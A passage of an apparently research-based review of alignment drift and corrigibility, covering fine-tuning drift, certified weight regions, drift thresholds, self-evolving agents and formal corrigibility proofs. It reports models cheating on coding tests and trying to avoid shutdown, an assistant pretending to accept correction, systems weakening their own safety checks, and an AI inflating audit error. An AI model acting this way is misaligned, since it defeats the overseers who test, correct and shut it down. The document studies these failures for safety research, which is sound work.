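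Their own experiment was small. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it dilemmas in the form of emails. In one, the model could mislead legislators about AI off-switches to protect its freedom to operate. Llama's choices hardly changed. GPT-4o mini drifted more, but its misaligned choices became more common and then less common, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The experiment also covers only the first half of the hypothesis, because nobody selected updates for apparent alignment.

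Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret. Westover's working notes, *Alignment drift*, warn that fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, causing it to pick bad options out of confusion. They suggest asking the model which option common-sense morality favours. If it still answers correctly but chooses the bad one more often, confusion is a less likely explanation.

In the fine-tuning experiments, similar instruction data removed refusals from a smaller Llama model. A model can therefore lose one behaviour while another stays steady, and testing only the steady one would not reveal the loss.

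### A test that measures one coordinate of two

Suppose a system has two coordinates, and it is safe only if both are between −1 and 1. Developers can measure m, and at each update they remove a tenth of its deviation from zero. They have no measurement of u:

next m = 0.9m + noise

next u = u + noise

Both start at 0, and each gets its own normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every update. The variance of m settles at about 0.053, the solution of v = 0.81v + 0.01, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.23. The variance of u grows by 0.01 at every update.

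| Updates | Spread of m | Spread of u | Chance that u is outside the safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 400 | 0.23 | 2.0 | 62% |

After 400 updates, m has about a one in 76,000 chance of being outside the safe range, so the system tests as stable. That result is accurate, but u will have left the safe range at some point in about 98 percent of such systems. Testing m more often or more precisely would not help, because m carries no information about u.

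A weak correction to u would stop the accumulation. If each update removed 2 percent of u, the spread of u would level off at about 0.5. Without the correction, the spread reaches that level after 25 updates and keeps growing.

In this example, correcting m has no effect on u, but one of Clymer and colleagues' toy models shows that correction can make the unmeasured part worse. A detector measures the system's alignment plus a bias, capped at 1, and training can raise the reading through either. If a random nudge lowers alignment by 0.01 and the detector is noiseless, training restores the reading by raising alignment and bias by 0.005 each, so half of the loss is permanent. After 100 such nudges, alignment has fallen by 0.5 and the detector still reads 1. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. In a real model, such a penalty would exist if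 fooling the detector also damaged useful abilities.

Their second toy model concerns the speed of drift. Each of 10,000 simulated agents has its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step. The developers can detect misalignment in only some of them, and they replace those they catch with new aligned agents. Fast-drifting agents tend to disappear early, so the aligned share falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If it fell 3 percentage points with each doubling of the steps, for example, it would fall about 30 points over a thousand steps and about 60 over a million. The actual rate depends heavily on how many slow-drifting agents there are at the start, so the model can't show whether drift would matter in practice.

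*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a real case in which a test missed a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice with a varying share of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful. But measurements of its internal activations shifted steadily as the share of harmful examples rose, and so did its answers when Kaplan turned reasoning off. A developer who tested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have approved a model that behaved worse as soon as an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

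Small changes can also add up when each one is below a test's detection limit. Kaplan's method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. Suppose the limit is 3 points and every update shifts behaviour by 0.5 points in the same direction. Comparing each version with the previous one would never reveal the drift, but comparing each version with the original would reveal it after six updates.

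### Keeping the weights inside a certified region

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) limit the weights directly. Their method looks for a connected region around the current weights in which every setting of the weights provably meets a specification, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. They call this region a *locally invariant domain*. The proof covers every point in the region, whereas researchers map a weight-space safety basin by sampling points.

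The largest such region is too hard to compute, so the method searches for a large box that gives each weight its own permitted interval. It checks the box by applying interval arithmetic to the ranges of weights. Suppose a classifier multiplies two inputs by weights of 2 and −1, adds the results, and is right if the total is positive. For the inputs 1 and 1, the total is 1. If each weight can move by up to r, the total falls by at most 2r, so every setting in the box is right on this example as long as r is below 0.5.

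After each training step, the method moves any weight outside its interval to the nearest permitted value. If the interval is 1.5 to 2.5 and training proposes 2.7, the weight becomes 2.5. The weights are therefore guaranteed to stay inside the box after any number of updates, whatever data or training algorithm the developer uses. The same operation returns the weights to the box in one step from any starting point. Both properties hold only if someone enforces the intervals, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train them without doing so.

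The certificate also depends on the examples used to check it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N examples and confidence 1 − β. At 99 percent confidence, the margin is about 4.8 percentage points of accuracy with 1,000 examples and about 1.5 with 10,000. These examples must not be the ones used to adjust the box, because the box could then look safer than it is.

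Each new task the model has to remember adds another box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap. The overlap can only shrink, so the model has less and less room to learn unless the developer keeps some old data and computes a new box.

The largest box is not always the most useful, since it may allow large changes only to weights that hardly matter. In one test, a small network had to learn a second pair of handwritten digits without forgetting the first. With the standard box, it reached 20 percent accuracy on the second pair. Accuracy rose to 73 percent when the researchers froze 82.5 percent of the weights, using a little data from the second task in advance to choose which ones to leave free. This method helps only if the developer knows roughly what the next update will be for.

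The method also works on classifiers built on large language models, but only on their final layer. In the experiments, unchanged models from OpenAI, Alibaba and others converted text into numerical representations, and a single linear layer used these to detect hate speech. This layer was certified and then updated on five other datasets. The certificates guaranteed useful minimum accuracy on the original data, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new data. In deeper networks, the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer, so the proof allows little or no change to the early layers.

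The method has not yet certified how a chatbot behaves as its weights change. Safe conversation is also much harder to specify than a classifier's accuracy. If the specification covers only m, the box limits how far the weights can move but doesn't prove that u stays safe. Earlier experiments showed that moving the weights a short distance can change behaviour greatly.

### Drift thresholds and stopping rules

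Without a certified region, developers can measure drift and stop when it gets too large. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that repeatedly improves its own answers. In each cycle, Qwen3 8B attempts a task, and the system turns an evaluation of the answer into a prompt for the next attempt. The changes accumulate through these prompts, so the experiment resembles a long conversation more than repeated retraining.

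Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences between the current answer and the original one:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution of answers + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from the initial model, so they can detect small changes that add up. The process stops if the drift index exceeds 0.44, if an answer violates all its constraints, or if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high. It also stops after three cycles with almost no change in quality, or at a maximum number of cycles.

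| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

There were no constraint violations in the code or mathematics tasks, but there were 170 in the 63 truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications. The experiment can't show how much the safeguards helped, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without them. Their account of stability also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 and 91.5 percent.

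The index measures change, whether good or bad. Its meaning component is half of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two answers' representations, so an answer unrelated to the original scores 0.5 on this component, which adds only 0.19 to the index. A harmful answer in the same format and similar words could therefore stay below the threshold, and a thorough correction of a bad answer could exceed it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures distance from the wrong reference if the initial model is already misaligned.

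Their theory also assumes the restoring force it depends on. In one result, L is the most that drift can grow per unit of improvement in quality. If L is 0.5 and quality keeps improving by 0.02 per cycle, drift can grow by 0.01 every cycle. A later result uses the same L for the share of existing drift that carries over to the next cycle. An L below 1 then makes drift level off, but this doesn't follow from the first definition, because nothing in the first result removes old drift.

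Stopping doesn't remove it either. A halted system needs a saved earlier version to return to the safe region. Sahoo and colleagues recommend keeping one but did not test it as a means of recovery.

### Does isolation make erosion inevitable?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that no group of AI agents can remain safe while it keeps improving itself with no outside input. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

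Their proof represents human safety standards as an ideal distribution of outputs, π*, and the agents' combined state at round t as Θ(t). The group is isolated if, once we know Θ(t), knowing π* tells us nothing more about Θ(t+1). A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(π*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ(t)),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. An isolated group can't gain information about human standards that it didn't have at the start.

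However, the inequality allows the information to stay constant. Suppose the standard is one yes-or-no rule, and each round of updates has a 1 percent chance of flipping the stored copy. After 100 rounds, the copy is right only about 57 percent of the time. If the system instead keeps eleven copies with independent errors and resets them all to the majority value after each round, the chance of losing the rule within a million rounds is about 0.04 percent, provided the vote itself works. The group is still isolated, and it corrects its drift with information it had from the beginning.

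The agents learn from a limited sample of their own outputs, so rare responses may be missing. A type of response with a one in 10,000 chance is absent from a sample of 10,000 about 37 percent of the time. To get from "can't rise" to "falls", Wang and colleagues assume that when a response and everything similar to it are missing from the sample, that response's probability falls on average.

Some samples may miss a safe response, but others over-represent it. If the system copies the frequencies in its sample, these gains and losses cancel on average. Repeated sampling eventually eliminates variety, but not safe responses in particular. If 99 percent of responses are safe at first and nothing favours either kind, the system ends up entirely safe with 99 percent probability. Safety declines on average only if something favours unsafe responses, which is what the counting argument was meant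 to show.

The measure of safety also exaggerates the problem. Wang and colleagues measure how far the agents' outputs diverge from π*, so the divergence rises even if the agents settle on one safe response and stop giving the others. A group that answered every harmful request with the same refusal could count as having drifted.

A more likely cause of decline is selecting updates for something other than safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a system that keeps updates because they are useful, without safety constraints, can retain changes that are unsafe elsewhere. This can happen with or without isolation. Ordinary fine-tuning on outside data can also remove refusals, so outside input protects safety only if it carries information about safety and affects which updates are kept.

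Wang and colleagues' experiments don't separate these causes. They ran two self-improving systems based on Qwen3 8B for 20 rounds, one that retrained its weights and one that accumulated memories. Both became easier to jailbreak and less truthful. In the system that retrained its weights, the average harmfulness of responses under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experiments had no comparison group with outside feedback, so the decline can't be attributed to isolation. The examples from Moltbook, such as agents elaborating an invented lobster religion, are weaker evidence. The researchers selected them, and people set up the agents and can tell them what to post, so Moltbook is not isolated in the sense of the proof.

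*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports similar declines in safety in other systems after updates to models, memories, tools and workflows. In one computer-using agent, the rate of unsafe task completion rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. The survey calls it an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve safety.

One of Wang and colleagues' own remedies shows that isolation alone doesn't determine whether a system stays safe. They propose returning the group to a saved safe version when it drifts too far. The saved version contains only information from the start, so the system can still be isolated if that version counts as part of its state. But the saved version and the rule that restores it must remain intact through the updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if a system can modify its safety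 checks, it may find that weakening them improves its score.

### What a correcting loop needs from outside

A protected copy of the original standard can preserve what developers knew at the start, but they can't use it to detect a mistake in that standard or a change in what people want. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) notes that regulations, norms and known failure modes all change, so the target of alignment changes too. A system that returned perfectly to its original behaviour could still be outside the current safe set.

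The loop also needs a measurement that distinguishes safe updates from unsafe ones. In *DoppelVet*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that if two updates produce identical test results, no rule based on those results can accept one and reject the other, whatever its threshold. In their example, two updates both lead an agent to its destination with the same score and number of steps, but one makes the agent knock over some sushi on the way.

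Duan and colleagues' method searches for an alternative to a proposed update that has the same test results but visibly different behaviour. It runs both updates from the same starting state, and a language model then judges which is less safe. In simple grid worlds, the method cut the share of runs that degraded at some point during ten self-updates from 30.39 to 0.43 percent. In customer-service tasks, it ranked a harmful update above a harmless one about 83 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent without the comparison. The extra information comes from the full record of behaviour and the language model's understanding of safety, so the method can still miss harm that neither reveals. The researchers also caution that an update can be safer than the alternative and still be unsafe.

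Such checks have to continue after deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI that starts with largely benign motivations can develop dangerous ones during deployment, which a pre-deployment assessment would miss.

The two-coordinate example shows how often the outside information has to arrive. Suppose auditors measure u every n updates and remove the deviation they find. If their measurement error has a standard deviation of e, the standard deviation of u just before the next audit is √(e² + 0.01n). To keep this at or below 0.5, they need an audit at least every 21 updates if e is 0.2, and at least every 9 if e is 0.4. If the standard deviation of the noise in each update doubles, they need an audit at least every 5 updates when e is 0.2. An AI that worked against the audits could increase e, and once e reaches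 0.5, no frequency of auditing is enough.

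## Would an AI that accepts correction stay that way?

Auditing is much easier if the AI helps find its own faults instead of hiding them. Researchers call an AI that accepts correction *corrigible*. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) uses the word narrowly, for an agent that doesn't resist when authorised people change its goals. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses it more broadly, for an AI that helps its overseers notice and fix mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control.

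An agent that pursues a fixed goal is not corrigible by default. If its developers change the goal, the agent will stop working towards the original one, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

### An agent that prefers to have its errors fixed

Christiano argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent would become more corrigible over time. Here, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it tends to choose actions that bring it about. Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent whose preferences are a distorted copy of its overseer's would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can predict that the overseer would want its approximation to improve.

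Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that its user wants every email written formally. If its goal is to do what the user wants, it has a reason to welcome correction, whereas an assistant whose goal is to write formal emails has a reason to resist it. Agents that want to do what their users want would therefore converge even if they started with many different errors. Christiano calls this range of starting points a "broad basin of attraction".

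The basin argument is meant for agents that act on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent should switch off when asked. Such an agent doesn't need a precise theory of human values to predict that people object to being deceived, and a more capable agent should predict this better. An agent might instead accept correction only because this serves long-term values it shares with its overseer. Christiano warns that even a slight difference in values could then make the two adversaries.

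Christiano compares developing agents that accept correction to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. Some small changes could still push an agent out of the ravine, so developers have to design it to stay there under the likely changes. He describes the argument as "not at all formal".

### The argument as a basin guarantee

Christiano claims that a corrigible agent stays corrigible and that a partly corrigible agent becomes more so. A basin guarantee would separate these claims, since the first is about forward invariance and the second is about return. The table lists what a guarantee would need.

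| Part of the guarantee | Christiano's version | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's preferences, including those it passes to successors | How to observe them |
| Safe set S | Agents that are corrigible in the broad sense | A test that a deceptive agent would fail |
| Correcting force | The agent's preference for having its errors fixed, and the work of fixing them | Its strength |
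| Perturbations | Training errors, imperfect copying into successors, drift as agents become more capable | A limit on their size |
| Recovery region R | Agents that are "close enough" | A measure of distance |
| Return time T and failure probability δ | Agents "tend to" improve "over time" | Both figures |

The missing measure of distance is the most serious gap. How often an AI departs from its supervisor's wishes is a poor guide to whether it will return. An AI might always do what its supervisor wants, except that it will never let Amazonian frogs go extinct. The exception would hardly ever matter, so the AI might seem 99.9 percent corrigible, but it is outside the basin because it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. Another AI might misunderstand its supervisor every day and still be inside the basin, because it accepts each correction.

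The limit on perturbations is also circular. Christiano writes that the agent will keep managing its own drift unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility. This is true of any basin by definition, so developers can't use it to tell in advance how much drift is too much.

### Stability in a million directions

Critics object that the agent has to recover from a change in any direction, and a network with a million weights can change in a million independent directions. If each direction had a 99.999 percent chance of being stable, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them were stable would be about one in 22,000.

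Defenders reply that the directions aren't independent. Valleys are common, even though the ground has to rise in every compass direction at once, because the same geological processes shape all the directions together. If the directions were independent, as the critics assume, valleys would hardly exist. Similarly, an agent that notices and reverses changes to its goals can use one mechanism to correct changes in many directions. Most conceivable changes would also make an AI worse at everything, so learning and self-modification should follow relatively few directions.

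Which directions training takes may matter more than how many there are. In the fine-tuning experiments, models tolerated large random changes but did not tolerate much smaller changes towards harmful data. Real updates may follow only a few directions, but some of those can be dangerous.

The critics have a stronger point about where the correcting force comes from. Training pushes back against changes that worsen the loss function, a score it tries to reduce. For instance, if a network learning to predict text changes in a way that makes its predictions worse, training corrects it. But nobody has a loss function for corrigibility, because a deceptive agent can take the same actions as a corrigible one and get the same score. The agent would have to monitor and correct itself, and a single change could damage both its goals and its monitoring.

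### Goals that change through learning

An AI's goals might also change because it learns something true. In one of the critics' examples, an assistant devoted to its user learns how much she loves her best friend. It comes to care about the friend too, and decides it would disobey the user if she tried to harm him. It is no longer corrigible, and if she later tells it to always obey her, it may only pretend to agree.

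Defenders answer that a capable agent would guard against such changes. People who oppose murder wouldn't take a pill that made them slightly more willing to kill, partly because it would also make them more willing to take the next pill. Any goal can drift, not just corrigibility, and defenders expect agents to get better at keeping their goals stable as they become more intelligent.

The comparison with a pill assumes the agent knows what the change will do. The assistant in the example only read about psychology and thought about its user, and it couldn't have foreseen the effect of an insight it hadn't yet had. Greater intelligence would solve the problem only if agents learned to keep their goals stable before they became capable of serious damage. Neither side has evidence about which would come first.

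### How much of the correction comes from engineers

Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the basin mainly describes how engineers work. They test a system, find a fault, work out its cause and change the design. A corrigible agent allows this process to continue, but it stops once the tests no longer reveal faults.

Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they need a theory of waves and corrosion as well as more lake tests. An AI faces its equivalent of the storm after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Engineers have no comparable theory of how such experience changes an AI's goals. If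 they train away each bad behaviour they see, they may leave its cause in place and lose the evidence that anything is wrong.

Gillen argues that a corrigible AI may not warn its engineers that its goals could change. Before the new conditions arrive, it can only speculate about them, just as the engineers do, and once its goals have changed, it may no longer want to give a warning. Readers of the post asked why there couldn't be a stage in between, when the AI notices the change and still wants to report it. One pointed out that people often lose their religion gradually, with growing doubts. Gillen accepts that some changes could be this gradual but expects many to be too quick or too messy to catch.

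A simple model shows how both sides could be partly right. Let e be the distance between the agent's aims and the overseer's, from 0 to 1, and let the agent's willingness to be corrected be 1 − e. With a fully willing agent, engineers can find and fix a share k of the error in each round. New errors add up to 0.05 per round, so in the worst case

next e = e − k × e(1 − e) + 0.05.

| Share of the error that engineers can fix (k) | Where the error settles | Largest error from which it recovers |
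|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | just under 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.28 | just under 0.72 |
| below 20% | it keeps growing | none |

At k = 50 percent, the basin is broad, as Christiano claims. The agent's willingness follows the same rule in every row, but the basin shrinks as engineers get worse at finding errors and disappears when k falls below 20 percent. If k is zero, even an agent that always welcomes correction drifts by up to 0.05 per round, just as unmeasured properties can drift when developers rely on a fixed test. The numbers are invented, but any correction that needs both a willing agent and a visible error will behave similarly.

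In these terms, Gillen expects k to fall close to zero for the errors that matter most, and considers this route to advanced AI "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen reached this estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every test and judging how likely each one is, and admits the method is rough and could be biased in either direction. The estimate is a reason to measure k, for example by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many the engineers find, but it doesn't establish that k is small.

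Potham and Harms (2025) propose making the agent more willing to accept correction by giving it only one goal, to empower a designated person to guide and correct it. This removes competing goals that could give the agent a reason to resist. It doesn't by itself make hidden errors easier to find, although an agent that searches for its own flaws would help. Harms told interviewer Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody had tested the idea with benchmarks or training runs.

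*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a related method, which modifies a goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates. In a small experiment, language models had to write code that passed a series of tests. The models cheated about 90 percent of the time and were nearly always caught, which gave them a reason to avoid being shut down. When the prompt gave them the modified goal, they stopped trying to avoid shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can follow a corrigible goal supplied in its prompt, but not whether it would keep that goal through further training or return to it after losing it.

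### Whether the overseer's values are a safe place to end up

Even if correction works perfectly, it only brings the agent closer to what its overseer wants. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that the overseer's preferences may be distorted too. Overseers may give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or misjudge the dangers of new technology. The overseer and the AI then form a system with distorted values, which would end up somewhere good only if there were a basin of attraction around human values as well as one around corrigibility.

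If human values do have such a basin, the special case for corrigibility is weaker, because an AI that tried to learn human values directly and got them slightly wrong could also converge on the right ones. One reader replied that a corrigible AI at least keeps mistakes reversible, while an AI that acts on its best guess at human values might make that guess permanent. Dai answered that overseers who refuse to reconsider could make their own mistakes permanent through a corrigible AI. Developers might even find it easier to spot a problem in the values an AI had learned.

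Another reader noted that people correct the AI, but the AI also shapes the society in which later overseers grow up. This process could have several stable end points, each acceptable to the people living in it, and some of them might seem terrible to us. The state in a basin guarantee would therefore have to include the overseers' values. The safe set also can't be defined as whatever the overseers approve of, because the system could then reach it by changing the overseers.

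A later proposal sets out conditions under which an AI would converge on full alignment with human values:

1. It is willing to change how it ranks outcomes, because it accepts that its present ranking may be a mistake.
2. It cares about what people want, and uses that as the standard for the change.
3. Repeated changes make progress overall and never take it out of the basin on the way.

The proposal holds that a capable AI could reach the first condition by reasoning. The AI's current ranking will always favour keeping itself, so the AI can't use it to tell whether a replacement would be better. An AI built by people should instead ask what they intended. The edge of the basin would be where the AI's concern for its creators equals its concern for itself.

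These conditions are more specific than "close enough", but they assume much of what a guarantee has to prove. The proposal needs the second condition because an AI can understand an argument about what its creators intended without being motivated to act on it. The third condition restates the claim that the process converges.

### Asking models whether they want to change

If AI systems have a pull towards alignment, models from different companies might show similar preferences about how they should be modified. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports a survey of 22 models from five companies in late 2025. It covered 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "intelligent". Each model rated from 1 to 5 how much it would want more of each trait, and how much it would want less. With five repeats, this gave about 1,700 answers per model.

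The survey's author scored each trait from −2 to +2 for how aligned it was, then calculated how strongly each model's answers correlated with those scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the answers followed the scores perfectly, and 0 would mean the two were unrelated. Some of the correlation could come from models preferring pleasant words, so a second analysis controlled for how positive each word sounds to people.

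| Model | Correlation with alignment scores | After removing the effect of pleasant words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.733 | 0.522 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.723 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.672 | 0.355 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.601 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.579 | 0.199 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.037 | −0.293 |

Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. But the figures varied widely between companies, and after the adjustment they were negative for all six Grok models, significantly so for four. The author concludes that alignment is a target most companies train towards, rather than a state models would reach on their own.

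One reader objected that Grok's developer, xAI, may have deliberately trained it away from a friendlier default. If so, Grok's answers would show that training can overcome a pull toward that default, but wouldn't rule the pull out. The author accepted this but replied that the pull can't be very strong.

Self-reports are weak evidence for either view. GPT-4o strongly opposed becoming more manipulative, although critics had accused it of flattering and manipulating its users. Grok 4.1 gave "more scheming" the lowest possible rating in one run and the highest in another. Models also learn during training which answers people approve of, and their answers here had no consequences. One proposal for a better test is to ask models whether they want a change, fine-tune them towards it, and see whether those that objected are harder to change.

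That test would measure whether a model resists change, not whether it returns after being changed. Resistance can also conflict with corrigibility, because a model that resists changes it rates poorly may also resist a necessary correction. The scoring hides this conflict by counting both "honest" and "obedient" as aligned. Most models gave high ratings to becoming more honest and helpful, with averages between 3.9 and 5, but their averages for traits such as "obedient", "submissive" and "controllable" were between 1.2 and 3.8. If models are pulled towards being friendly assistants, that pull may not extend to accepting control.

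### What formal proofs cover

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on corrigibility, argued that people should rely on it only if it is simple enough to formalise and check. Christiano instead expected AI systems to learn it from human supervision. In 2017, he put the odds of finding a clean and useful concept at about even.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) formalizes corrigibility, building on conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. These require the agent to shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, build only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise do its task.

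In a one-round game, the assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either approve it or switch the assistant off. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and each score is between −1 and 1. If the assistant acts without approval, it loses 7 and gains at most 4 for truthfulness and 1 for the task, for a total of at most −2. If it waits, it gains 7 and loses at most 4 for truthfulness, 3 for side effects and 1 for the task, for a total of at least −1. Waiting never affects the off switch, so that score is zero. Waiting always gives a higher total, whatever the task. Nayebi uses similar comparisons to prove that the best strategy is also truthful and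 cautious.

The result is close to true by construction, since the largest weight directly rewards waiting for approval. It is useful because it shows how large the weights must be for the task never to outweigh the safety scores. But it doesn't ensure a good outcome. Nayebi shows that a perfectly corrigible assistant does harm if a careless overseer approves every harmful proposal, which is a simple case of Dai's problem.

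The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose the assistant's learned utility is never off by more than m, and its strategy falls short of the best one by at most c. With the weights above, the chance of a violation is at most 2.33 × (c + 4m). To keep this bound below 1 percent with perfect planning (c = 0), m has to be about 0.001 or less, on a scale that runs from −20 to 12. (The scores for the off switch and for side effects are never positive, so they can only lower the total.) The abstract describes the permitted error as an average, but the proof works only if the limit holds in every possible situation, so a low average error on a test set would not be enough.

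The guarantee weakens quickly over several rounds. The agent discounts the future, so a reward one round later counts for γ times as much. Each safety margin has to outweigh everything the agent could gain later by breaking a rule now. Since the weights also have to stay in order, this requires γ to be below 1/11. Nayebi writes that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 at best, but this treats the weights separately. Raising a lower weight forces the higher ones up, which increases what the agent could gain in later rounds. Reinforcement learning often uses γ near 0.99, so the theorem as stated covers only extremely short-sighted agents. For other agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards but doesn't work out the resulting bound.

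A second problem is that a short-sighted agent hardly values later rounds, so it loses very little by misbehaving in them, and even a tiny planning error leaves room for late violations. Nayebi's bound is proportional to the error and grows by a factor of 1/γ with each extra round. Over ten rounds, this multiplies the error by about 29,500 if γ is 1/3 and about 2.6 billion if γ is 1/11. A larger γ would slow this growth but break the condition on the margins.

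Nayebi also models the gradual loss of human control as a number from 0 to 1. If the agent follows the rules, this number doesn't rise on average. That only guarantees that the chance of it passing 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96 percent, which is too weak a bound to be useful in practice. Nothing in the rules lowers the number, so people don't regain control they have already lost. The theorem therefore covers staying in the safe set, but not the return to it that a basin guarantee requires.

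Christiano hoped that a corrigible agent would choose to pass on its overseer's preferences to its successors. Nayebi instead assumes that every successor receives an exact copy of the five scores, so the proof doesn't cover errors that build up from one version to the next.

Holtman's safety layer comes closer to providing a correcting force. Holtman proves that, in a large class of "non-hostile" worlds, adding the layer gives an agent an incentive to protect key parts of it. In a hostile world, an attacker may be strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman leaves open how to make the agent fail gracefully if that happens.

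After someone tampers with an agent, people first need to find out whether it is still safe. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. An agent could run a computer program and misbehave only if the program finishes. A procedure that could judge every such agent could also tell whether any program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This doesn't rule out a proof for a particular agent designed to be checkable.

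Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is more practical, since an auditor can simulate it many times. Nayebi claims that this can efficiently identify agents with no chance of a violation within the limit. But the procedure in the proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 25 percent, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. A stricter threshold would help, but sampling can't distinguish a zero chance from a very small one. For example, an auditor who sees no violations in 300 independent runs can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the violation rate is below about 1 percent.

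## What would a high-probability claim about a learning system have to show?

When an auditor sees no violations in 300 runs, the resulting bound on the violation rate applies only to the agent, tasks and judging method used in those runs. A developer who claims that a learning system returns to safety "with high probability" has to specify all three and test each part of the claim.

| What the developer has to establish | How to test it |
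|---|---|
| The recorded state is complete | Restore a saved copy and check that it behaves like the original |
| People can apply the definition of the safe set S, and the judge's error is known | Give the judge failures that people have already identified, and count the misses |
| Real disturbances stay within the limit W | Compare W with a random sample of real use |
| The system returns after a push | Push copies deliberately, and keep unpushed copies for comparison |
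| It returns by the deadline T | Time it from the push, including the time before anyone notices |
| The claim still holds after an update | Repeat the trials, or let the claim expire |

### State, safe set and disturbance limit

The state of a deployed assistant includes its weights, the conversation, its system prompt, stored memories, connected tools and filter settings. Developers can easily leave something out of their record of this state, and whatever they omit can drift unnoticed through many updates. They can check the record by saving the state of 1,000 live conversations, restoring each one elsewhere and giving the copy the same next message that the original received. If the copies refuse twice as often as the originals, the record lacks something that affects refusals.

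The safe set needs a definition that people apply consistently. If two teachers label the same 200 tutoring conversations as safe or unsafe and disagree about 20, the definition is too vague to support a claim of a 0.1 percent failure rate, because their 10 percent disagreement rate is 100 times larger. The definition also has to require useful answers, or an assistant that refused every request would pass.

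To set the disturbance limit, the developer can collect disturbances from deployment logs, such as false claims that users insist on or hidden instructions in web pages, and draw from them at random in the trials. Limiting message length would work less well, because length is a poor measure of how disruptive a message is. With disturbances drawn from the logs, W describes real use during a stated period. W has to change if use changes, for example because pupils start sharing a new trick.

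### How many trials a percentage needs

Each trial compares a perturbed copy of a conversation with an unperturbed one, so that noise isn't mistaken for recovery. The trial counts as a failure if the perturbed copy is still outside the safe region S at the deadline or ends before returning to it.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million, with more needed if any trial fails.

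| Failures seen | Trials needed for an upper bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 0.1 percent, and the developer extends the test from 3,000 trials to 4,750 after one failure and to 6,300 after two. The system then passes about 9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the test always ends at 3,000 trials. Retraining and retesting after each failed test is even riskier. If 20 successive versions all have a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one completes 3,000 trials without a failure is 64 percent.

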